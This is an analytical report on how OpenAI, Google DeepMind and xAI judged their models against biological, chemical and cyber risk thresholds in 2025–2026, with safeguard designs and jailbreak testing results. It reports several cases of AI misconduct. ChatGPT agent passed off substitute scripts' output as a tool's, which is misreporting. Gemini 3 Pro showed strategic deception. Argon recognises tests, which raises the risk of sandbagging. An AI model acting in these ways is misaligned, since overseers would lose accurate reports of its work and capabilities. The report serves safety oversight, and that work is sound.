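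According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level overall but better at tasks that require finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in one request. In a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, the agent partly succeeded and got past an error that had stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

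Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They judged its answers comparable to a specialist's but found it weaker at carrying out tasks. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months and thousands of dollars.

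That finding bears directly on OpenAI's definition of a novice, which covers anyone with a basic technical background. The experts saw a serious remaining barrier for inexperienced undergraduates but substantial help for graduate students with some lab experience, so whether they saw substantial help for novices depends on whether the term includes those graduate students.

### What changed the classification

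OpenAI explained that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning addresses the problem Anthropic had called the frog-boiling effect.

The argument supports treating ChatGPT agent as High, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't treat o3 the same way. The two models scored about the same on most biology tests, so if OpenAI could not rule out High for the agent, it is hard to see how it had ruled out High for o3. OpenAI did not reclassify o3 in the system card or name a test that o3 had failed and the agent had passed.

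Two things could explain why OpenAI began treating its models as High in July. The agent's ability to search and combine sources was new, and a novice would need that sort of help. OpenAI's safeguards were also ready by then, after a trial run on o3 and other models. Building them before a formal finding was good practice. But if OpenAI chose the date because the safeguards were ready, the classification is weaker evidence of when the danger appeared.

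### Four layers of protection

OpenAI designed its safeguards around a sequence of steps someone might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It worked with outside experts to identify which steps were necessary and where AI help would matter most. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices, but the company also planned for experts who might use the model to modify known agents.

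OpenAI derived three classes of content from this work. The first is help with weaponisation that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The second is detailed assistance with designing, growing or releasing a self-replicating agent, which could also serve vaccine research. The third is general scientific explanation, which users are allowed to see.

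The protections then work in sequence:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponisation requests and to give only high-level answers to dual-use ones, meaning those that could serve research or an attack.
- A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology. It passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer.
- Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, look for users who seek dangerous help. OpenAI can ban them, and in extreme cases may notify the police.
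- A response team fixes jailbreaks that it learns about from social media, production traffic and a bug bounty.

OpenAI also planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted version for work such as biodefence. By June 2026 it was limiting access to an entire model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology research preview open only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

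Like Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers, the published system focuses on biology. In its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but in the ChatGPT agent card it described a threat model, a taxonomy and a filter for biology. It did not say how it would stop someone seeking help with a nerve agent, beyond the model's general training to refuse illicit requests.

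### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI published more measurements of its safeguards than Anthropic had in May. It trained the model to answer safely and relied on monitors to catch the remaining unsafe answers. The trained model answered safely 87.9% of the time on prompts that experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates had written to defeat it, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not consider High. On risky prompts resembling real traffic, the trained model answered safely 96.9% of the time.

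The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content. On a set of hard examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content, and about a third of its alarms were false. The set included attacks that got past an earlier version, so the 16% miss rate overstates how much the monitor would miss in ordinary traffic. But a skilled attacker would send hard examples, and on those the monitor was well short of near-perfect.

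Outside testers also attacked the whole system. Sixteen red-teamers with biosafety doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it fixed each of these before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. But it judged the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

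The UK AI Security Institute found the most damaging attacks. OpenAI gave it information an ordinary attacker would lack, including the monitors' reasoning and the text of the content policy. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing. This made the product safer but did not show how long it would have taken to find another attack.

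OpenAI tested its account enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. The system flagged every active red-teamer for review, and staff banned them all. That is a good result against people who ask openly and often. OpenAI did not publish how quickly it bans people or how often a banned person returns with a new account. Its framework lists a similar measure, testers' success in creating accounts undetected, as an example of useful evidence.

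### The novice study

In its one experiment with novices, OpenAI recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or technology but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long questions on producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They took one with a search engine and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent available.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
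|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, a rise in scores of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are fair evidence against an effect that large, but they don't rule out a moderate effect for abrin.

The participants used the product with its safeguards switched on, so the study can help show whether the safeguards work, but not whether the underlying model had reached High. Anthropic's trial could address that question because it had used a version of Claude without safeguards. OpenAI had recently moved away from what it called the "flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model.

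OpenAI relies too heavily on the study in its account of the remaining risk. The company considered whether a user could collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them. It rated that risk low because the novices had gained no significant uplift. But the novices had an hour per quiz, while OpenAI's own threat model describes an attacker who works for weeks or months.

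### Promised disclosures and published evidence

The table compares the system card with the framework's requirements, including some that OpenAI had promised to meet only internally. OpenAI described the card's safeguards section as a public summary of its Safeguards Report.

| Item | What OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in all three categories | Results for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with the last two below High | Disclosed |
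| Indicative thresholds (preset warning scores) | Human baselines, none of which it identified as an indicative threshold | Not disclosed |
| Reasons for deployment | The precautionary classification, and the SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient | Disclosed, without a measure of "sufficient" |
| Safeguards and their performance | The design of each layer and test results for most | Largely disclosed |
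| Residual risk | Undiscovered jailbreaks and four smaller risks, each with a reason for accepting it | Disclosed in words, with no estimate of likelihood |
| Security controls of the High standard | One paragraph of general measures | Asserted at most |

The framework doesn't explicitly promise to publish the indicative thresholds, so OpenAI didn't breach it by withholding them. But without them, an outsider can't tell whether the scores crossed those thresholds or the SAG acted on judgement alone, and the two cases would support different conclusions about o3.

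Security is the weakest part of the record. The High standard in OpenAI's framework includes round-the-clock monitoring, several approvals for critical changes, strict limits on who can reach the models, and regular independent audits with publicly summarised findings. The system card listed access control, limits on outbound data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, in nearly the same words as OpenAI's June notice. OpenAI never said it met the High standard. It wrote that it was implementing safeguards "consistent with" a High model, which may or may not include security. It cited no audit and didn't say when the controls were in operation, though the framework requires them during development.

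OpenAI also made no separate case about harm the model might cause on its own initiative. The question of whether the framework already required such a report matters more for OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity ratings.

### Industry-leading, with reservations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a favourable assessment of the release. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High before the company had firm evidence, for its detailed system card and for the extent of its outside testing, and presented these as practices for other developers to copy. The article leaves open important questions about how well the system resists jailbreaks, how OpenAI will vet researchers who want wider access, and how quickly the company can intervene against a malicious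 user.

OpenAI deserves the praise for acting early, but Teran's last question points to the weakest assumption in its case. OpenAI expected attackers to need weeks of access, which would give its monitors and reviewers time to notice them. This works if users cannot keep a jailbreak running for that long. Someone with a reliable jailbreak that the monitors miss would trigger few alerts, and someone who does get caught can try again under another name. The seven attacks the UK institute found show that early versions had universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's main answer was that new ones would be hard to find and that it would learn of them quickly once they became public. This does not address an attacker who finds one and keeps it secret.

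### GPT-5 and "organizational readiness"

Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a system that passes easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, again without definitive evidence. This time SecureBio ran its tests in full, ten times each, on both the new model and o3.

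| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

The new model scored slightly below o3 on three of the four tests. On longer tasks, SecureBio similarly found that the helpful-only version was slightly better than its o3 counterpart on some and slightly worse on others. The helpful-only version scored 42.9% on the human pathogen questions, lower than the ordinary gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI uses helpful-only models to approximate what an attacker could extract, so the lower score suggests that this one understated the risk.

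OpenAI's reason for the classification also changed. In July it suggested that many small gains might have pushed its models over the threshold. In August it wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp", and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. The policy is candid, and it is reasonable because OpenAI does not have to re-argue the case for every update and the safeguards stay in place if one turns out stronger than expected. But "High" now described how OpenAI chose to run a product, and outsiders could learn little from it about what the model could do.

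OpenAI disclosed one indicative threshold for GPT-5, a score of 36.4% on a new test of 156 questions about faults in unpublished laboratory protocols. That is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3, so this test distinguished the two models no better than the other tests did.

GPT-5 was the first High model in OpenAI's API, which companies use to build models into their own products, so the safeguards now had to work for outside developers too. When a dangerous request comes through the API, OpenAI may not know whether it came from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can assign to each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole company. The identifier was optional at first, but OpenAI could withdraw access from developers who declined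 to use it after repeated harmful requests.

OpenAI reused the monitor accuracy results from ChatGPT agent instead of running new tests, as its framework permits. It did commission new attacks on the combined system. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology reported 46 possible jailbreaks through the API in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon and that its monitor would have blocked all three. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 good reports, a success rate just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

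The UK AI Security Institute again got further, finding a jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI had reported fixing all the institute's attacks on ChatGPT agent, but the GPT-5 system card, published on release day, said this jailbreak "is being patched". OpenAI argued that anyone developing it would have set off many warnings and been banned. That protects against the person who develops the jailbreak, but much less against someone who receives a finished copy. In its list of residual risks, OpenAI discussed "previously unknown" universal jailbreaks but did not mention this one.

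OpenAI therefore had safeguards in place before release, as its framework required, although a known jailbreak remained open. The SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but the published record doesn't show how it weighed that jailbreak.

Outside testers had no vote in that decision. METR, a non-profit, tested gpt-5-thinking for risks from autonomous behaviour and tentatively found them unlikely. It also said that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it got access, because such risks arise from use inside the company and from theft of the model's weights.

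### Testing gpt-oss for misuse after release

Earlier in August, OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI cannot monitor a downloaded model or ban its users, so under the framework it should test such a model after fine-tuning it (training it further) as an attacker might. OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model for biology and cybersecurity, and the SAG concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High.

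For gpt-oss, OpenAI still relied on the argument that the model lacked High capability, which it had just given up for its strongest models. It could not have classified gpt-oss as High as a precaution and still released it, as it did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, because the safeguards that made those releases acceptable do not work once people can download the model. A "below High" finding also has to hold for longer when a model's weights are public. If people later find better ways to draw out a hosted model's abilities, OpenAI can tighten the safeguards, but it cannot recall published weights.

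## 2025 and 2026: Google DeepMind reports early warnings for Gemini

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it, too, could not rule out that its model had reached its capability threshold for CBRN weapons. Google was the third leading developer to report a crossing in less than three months. But it reported the crossing as an "alert", because its framework places a warning line below each threshold.

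### What an alert requires

A model can set off an alert while it is still some way short of the critical capability level (CCL). Under version 2.0 of its framework, which applied until September 2025, Google DeepMind then had to assess how close the model was to the CCL, analyse the risk, and draw up a response plan for a governance body to approve. The plan could put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough, or it could consist of extra testing if the model was still far from the CCL.

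Google needed safeguards and an approved safety case before making a model generally available only if the model had reached a CCL. For the CBRN and cybersecurity CCLs, Google also recommended protecting model weights at the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It reasoned that the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from a CBRN model were unlikely to be able to steal one.

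Google set no deadline for deciding, after an alert, whether a model had reached the CCL. Until it decided, outsiders could not tell which duties applied.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a safety report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, but published no safety report with it. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google's safety framework contained no promise to publish reports on individual models, so any breach was of the 2023 and 2024 promises.

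Google treated the model as a preview. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, it said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available. This explains the delay but does little to justify it, since people were already using the model. Version 2.0 of the framework left the same gap between preview and general availability for safety cases.

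Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the first Gemini model to set off an alert. The alert concerned Cyber Uplift Level 1, which version 2.0 defined as help that cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google found that the model had not reached this CCL. By August, Google DeepMind reported that it had deployed mitigations and was testing more often, but did not describe the cybersecurity mitigations.

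### The CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think tests several hypotheses in parallel before answering. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests because the model was much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on the multiple-choice questions that began the CBRN tests. Specialists then graded its written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They found some answers more precise and potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get a user past all the difficult steps. Google had no written-answer test of its own for chemical weapons and relied on outside testers, as Anthropic had done.

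For this model Google added a red-teaming exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. They worked through specific scenarios, looking at everything a poorly resourced attacker would need. Google asked them how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the model would save. The experts estimated "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google said it issued the alert mainly because of this exercise and the model's general capabilities.

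Google published neither the experts' estimates nor the scenarios, which it withheld to prevent misuse. People outside Google therefore cannot compare "substantial uplift" with the result of Anthropic's trial, which in any case measured participants' work rather than expert opinion.

Google left the CCL open, writing that it needed further study to reach a final assessment. It nevertheless acted as if the model had reached the CCL. It wrote a safety case, which an alert alone did not require, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. By Google's account, the safeguards were in place on time:

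- Training and filters stop the model from giving answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack, and rate limits slow down anyone trying to extract them.
- An automated system reviews conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists.
- Google can disable the accounts of people whom the reviewers find to be misusing the model.
- Red teams keep attacking the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks.

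Google, like OpenAI, expected an attacker to need many interactions over a long period. But OpenAI published test results for its safeguards and Google did not, so outsiders can check that Google named the right kinds of safeguards but not how well they worked. Google also said that its security already matched the recommended RAND level, but it cited no audit.

Google published the card at the same time as the model, a clear improvement on its timing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the company did not name its external testers, and their results on CBRN and cybersecurity were still interim then.

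### Version 3.0 changes the thresholds

On 22 September 2025, while the Deep Think question was still publicly unresolved, Google replaced the framework with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which rewrote the CCLs behind both alerts.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Significant help to a low-resourced actor that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Uplift to low- to medium-resourced actors in "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale |
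| Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber Autonomy Level 1 | Drastically cheaper end-to-end attacks on poorly defended organisations | Dropped |
| After an alert | Response plan, with governance approval and a possible hold on deployment or development | Response plan, with no mention of approval or a hold |
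| After a CCL | Safety case approved before general availability | Safety case approved before any external deployment |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google intended the new definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. The old CBRN threshold was based on what an attacker could do with the model, while the new one is based on expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how likely they are to succeed. A model could greatly increase one person's ability to make a weapon but add little expected harm if hardly anyone is likely to attempt it.

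This doesn't necessarily make the new threshold harder to reach, because the threshold covers better-resourced attackers and drops the words "significantly" and "substantial". Version 3.0 doesn't specify the reference scenarios or what Google counts as severe, so it is unclear whether a given model is more or less likely to reach the new threshold.

Some of the other changes were clearly stricter. A preview like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now need an approved safety case if the model had reached a CCL. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the rule now also covered large-scale use inside Google. Google also added a CCL for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

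The new text was weaker on alerts. It also deleted Google's warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what other companies did, but Google may now count it in a model's favour that a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

### How Google closed the CBRN alert

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with two documents, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the much more detailed *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the second, Google returned to Deep Think, writing that it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met".

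The Deep Think alert therefore led to a stated finding, up to three and a half months after the release. But Google did not date the analysis, describe the evidence or say which definition of the CCL it had used. It mentioned "the updated FSF" only in the next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that it had judged Deep Think by the old definition. If it used the new one, the finding would not answer the question it left open in August.

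Google also reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under the new framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This is surprising because the model did at least as well as Deep Think on the published biology tests. It scored higher on a set of laboratory questions, notably those on DNA cloning, and showed no significant change on virology problems. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold because of its technical knowledge, so Gemini 3 Pro would probably have reached it too under the old approach. The change of framework is the most likely reason that it did not.

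Google did have new evidence suggesting that Gemini 3 Pro would not give significant uplift. Experts who tried to extract help from the model found only minimal uplift over a web search, mostly in time saved. Outside testers reported that it could save trained people time but gave less-trained people little help and sometimes made them worse off. Another outside team, which assessed radiological and nuclear weapons risks, rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades. Google considered this consistent with its own results because the model's answers were not complete or practical enough to give significant uplift.

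Google also drew on a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who used language models for physical laboratory work with novices who used only the internet. The trial tested practical skill, but its results were preliminary and Google published no figures from it. The Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, which was weaker than both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution but described them in less detail than it had in August. It mentioned continued red-teaming, and training and filters that block concrete help with attacks but allow textbook material. It did not mention human review of flagged conversations or the disabling of accounts. It also did not name the body that approved the launch, referring only to "internal decision making processes".

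### The cybersecurity alert continues

The cybersecurity alert remained in effect. Google's main test in this area is a set of hacking challenges covering four skills that real attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. In each challenge, the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text. Google focused on the 12 hardest, which it set at the level of an experienced professional.

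| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Alert reached, CCL left open | Alert not reached, CCL not reached |
| Cybersecurity | 4 of 12 hard challenges; alert reached, CCL not reached | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 in a harder set; alert reached, CCL not reached |
| AI research | Below the alert; one CCL not reached, the other "likely" not | Better on two tasks, still well below the alert; CCLs not reached |
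| Harmful manipulation | Not yet in the framework | Below the alert; CCL not reached |
| Undermining human control | 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness, 1 of 4 of stealth; CCLs not reached | The same counts; CCLs not reached |

The rise from 4 to 11 overstates the difference between the models. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools and 75 attempts at each challenge, compared with 50 for Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro also solved two challenges through unintended shortcuts, and Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Even so, few of the hard challenges were left unsolved. The same alert now covered a model that solved a third of them and one that solved almost all of them, so it was no longer much help in judging how close a model was to the CCL.

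Google had anticipated this and commissioned 13 challenges that were more realistic, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. Google took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

The new set is an improvement, but the conclusion goes further than the result. The CCL is about how much a model helps human attackers, and a model that fails to complete an attack alone may still carry out most of it for someone who can do the rest. Google had made a similar point in August, when it wrote that its tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google did not report how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed in each challenge, which would be useful to know.

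To test for harmful manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people. Some discussed a topic with the model, while others read flashcards with arguments for or against a position. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's views and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

The most uncomfortable result concerned the risk that the model might undermine human control. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its situation. This is an inability argument, and it will fail if later models become better at both.

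Google released the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents, the model again reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL, and the mitigations remained active. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google gave only a quick summary of its framework tests. He found no new alerts.

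By February 2026, four Gemini models had set off the cybersecurity alert in less than a year. Each time, Google said clearly whether the model had reached the CCL, rather than leaving the question open as it had for Deep Think. It responded to the alerts with more frequent testing, mitigations and a harder set of challenges. But outsiders had neither the response plans nor the score that triggers the alert, so they could not judge whether the warnings were changing any release decision.

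### Version 3.1 adds a lower tier

*Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, which Google published on 17 April 2026, introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs) for capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Unlike an alert, a TCL is itself a threshold. Before deploying a model externally, Google must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, but it needs a safety case only for a CCL.

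The first TCL covers CBRN weapons and has nearly the same wording as the CCL, with "significant" harm in place of "severe". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, welcomed the earlier trigger but objected that Google had not explained how the two levels of harm differ. This matters for a case like Deep Think's, because a future model that gives substantial help at some stages of making a weapon could fall under the TCL, the CCL or neither, depending on a distinction that only Google can apply.

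The second TCL covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". This description defined a CCL in version 3.0, so Google has moved it to a tier for less than severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with the quoted wording. The new rule is stronger in practice, because the old CCL was only illustrative and had no consequences for a release. Google must now periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from use inside the company.

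Version 3.1 also lets Google include "updating the alert threshold" in its response plan if it finds the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the CCL. Google could already adjust its alerts when progress was so fast that they no longer gave enough warning. It can now also raise a threshold that triggers an alert too early. That is sensible for a test that almost every new model passes, like the 12 hacking challenges. But it also means that Google can end an alert by changing the threshold, and the framework does not require it to announce the change.

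Google raised its recommended security for the misuse CCLs to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its standard in May 2025 by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers. The GovAI analysis praised Google's security change but called the new governance section thin, because Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

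### No CCL reached by July, then Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, discussed the thresholds in an interview about a programme against biological threats. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quotes her as saying that if the company were reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching". In Axios' paraphrase, she added that the threshold "has not yet been reached", citing tests that Google runs throughout development.

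The paraphrase doesn't make entirely clear whether she meant that no model had reached a CCL or that none had done so without adequate safeguards. The first reading fits Google's published findings up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. King's promise not to launch is also firmer than anything about alerts in version 3.1 of the framework, although it matches the framework's rule for CCLs.

Under the same programme, Google was giving trusted researchers and governments wider access to its models, and it classed this access as "low-risk" restricted releases. Version 3.1 lets Google skip the usual capability assessment for such releases if a governance body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL. The exception makes sense for a few vetted testers, but it means that people outside Google may use a model before the company has determined whether it has reached a CCL.

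On 30 September 2026, Google released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models, and said it would refine its guardrails before offering Argon more widely. Google restricted access to prevent misuse by hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

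Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than about its predecessors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to 217 pages, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. It includes separate assessments of the CBRN CCL and TCL, and sections on cybersecurity and independent outside testing. A shorter account on Google's blog, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), followed on 13 October, about two weeks after the first outside users got access.

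Google's findings were less reassuring than those for Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model card's summary of the frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". If any of these is a CCL, the policy Google set out with Gemini 3 Pro is to designate the model as one that may have reached that level and "mitigate accordingly". That would be the second crossing, after Deep Think. For a TCL, the framework calls for a response proportionate to a lower level of harm. In either case, Google could no longer justify the release solely on the grounds that the model fell short of the thresholds, as it largely had for Gemini 3 Pro.

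Mowshowitz praised the report's length but found parts frustrating because he often could not tell what a score meant. He also reported that Argon shows much more awareness of being tested. Gemini 3 Pro had already recognised some tests as artificial, though Google found no case of it deliberately doing badly. A model that can recognise a test could do badly on purpose, so a low score would be weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold.

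## 2025 and 2026: developers with comparable models that declared no crossing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their crossings themselves. To do so, a developer must set a capability threshold, test its models against it and publish the result. A developer that omits any of these steps will have no declared crossing, even if its model is as dangerous as theirs.

Because of this selection problem, the declared cases may show the more careful developers at their best, and an average drawn from them could make the industry look more careful than it is. The absence of a declaration proves little, since the developer may have a weaker model, may not have tested it properly, or may have added good safeguards without announcing a crossing. A developer that declares nothing also avoids scrutiny, whereas critics could question Anthropic's wording and security standard for Claude Opus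 4 because Anthropic had published a threshold and a set of duties.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had declared no crossing up to and including Grok 4.6, in August 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, declared one in April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic.

### Grok 4 arrives before its safety documents

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers of its Azure cloud service. That was eight days before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported a week after the release that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but had published no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release, and gives no reason for the delay.

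xAI's framework was also late. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that it expected to apply only to models not yet in development. It planned to update the draft within three months, but the finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), has the same August date as the model card. Grok 4 was therefore on sale for its first six weeks without a finished framework, and the draft may not have covered it.

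xAI tested Grok 4's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards removed. The model beat human experts on both biology tests for which xAI gave an expert score.

| Test | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 in the web app | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| 40 hacking challenges, without hints | 43% | Not reported | Not reported |

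xAI called biology the "area of highest concern" but concluded that Grok 4, with its safeguards, presented a low overall risk. The safeguards included training the model to refuse, standing instructions (a system prompt), and filters for biological and chemical weapons. xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, reasoning that governments tightly control the relevant information and materials. On cybersecurity, it cited outside testers, whom it did not name, who found the model below a human professional at carrying out complete attacks.

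These scores don't prove that Grok 4 could have helped a novice make a weapon, and xAI reported no trial with human participants. But similar results led other developers to investigate further and then say whether they could rule the capability out. xAI did not say in the card whether it could.

It is also unclear whether the safeguards were in place at launch, because xAI measured the versions available to customers in August and did not say when it switched on the filters. Microsoft ran its own evaluations and found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it offered directly through Azure, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

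### A threshold on answers, not abilities

xAI set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from an internal set that xAI developed with SecureBio. It must also be dishonest on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie.

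Both conditions concern the model's behaviour. A model with expert knowledge of weapons can meet the first by refusing nearly every restricted question, and a model without that knowledge fails it if it tries to answer them all. A new Grok could be able to coach a novice through making a virus without any change in its refusal rate. xAI could then truthfully report that the model had met both conditions, and the company would have no capability threshold to declare crossed.

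There is a reasonable case for always applying safeguards instead of waiting for proof of a dangerous capability, because the public is at risk from what a model actually tells people. xAI, for example, put biological and chemical filters on Grok 4 without formally finding that the model had such a capability.

But refusals give no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Unlike a capability threshold, xAI's answer rate also cannot show when the theft of a model has become more dangerous. xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis of several developers' safety claims, called this "very implausible" and noted that xAI had not justified it.

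A limit of 1 in 20 is also weak protection against a persistent attacker. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each result is independent, someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, but attackers can rephrase a question until the model answers.

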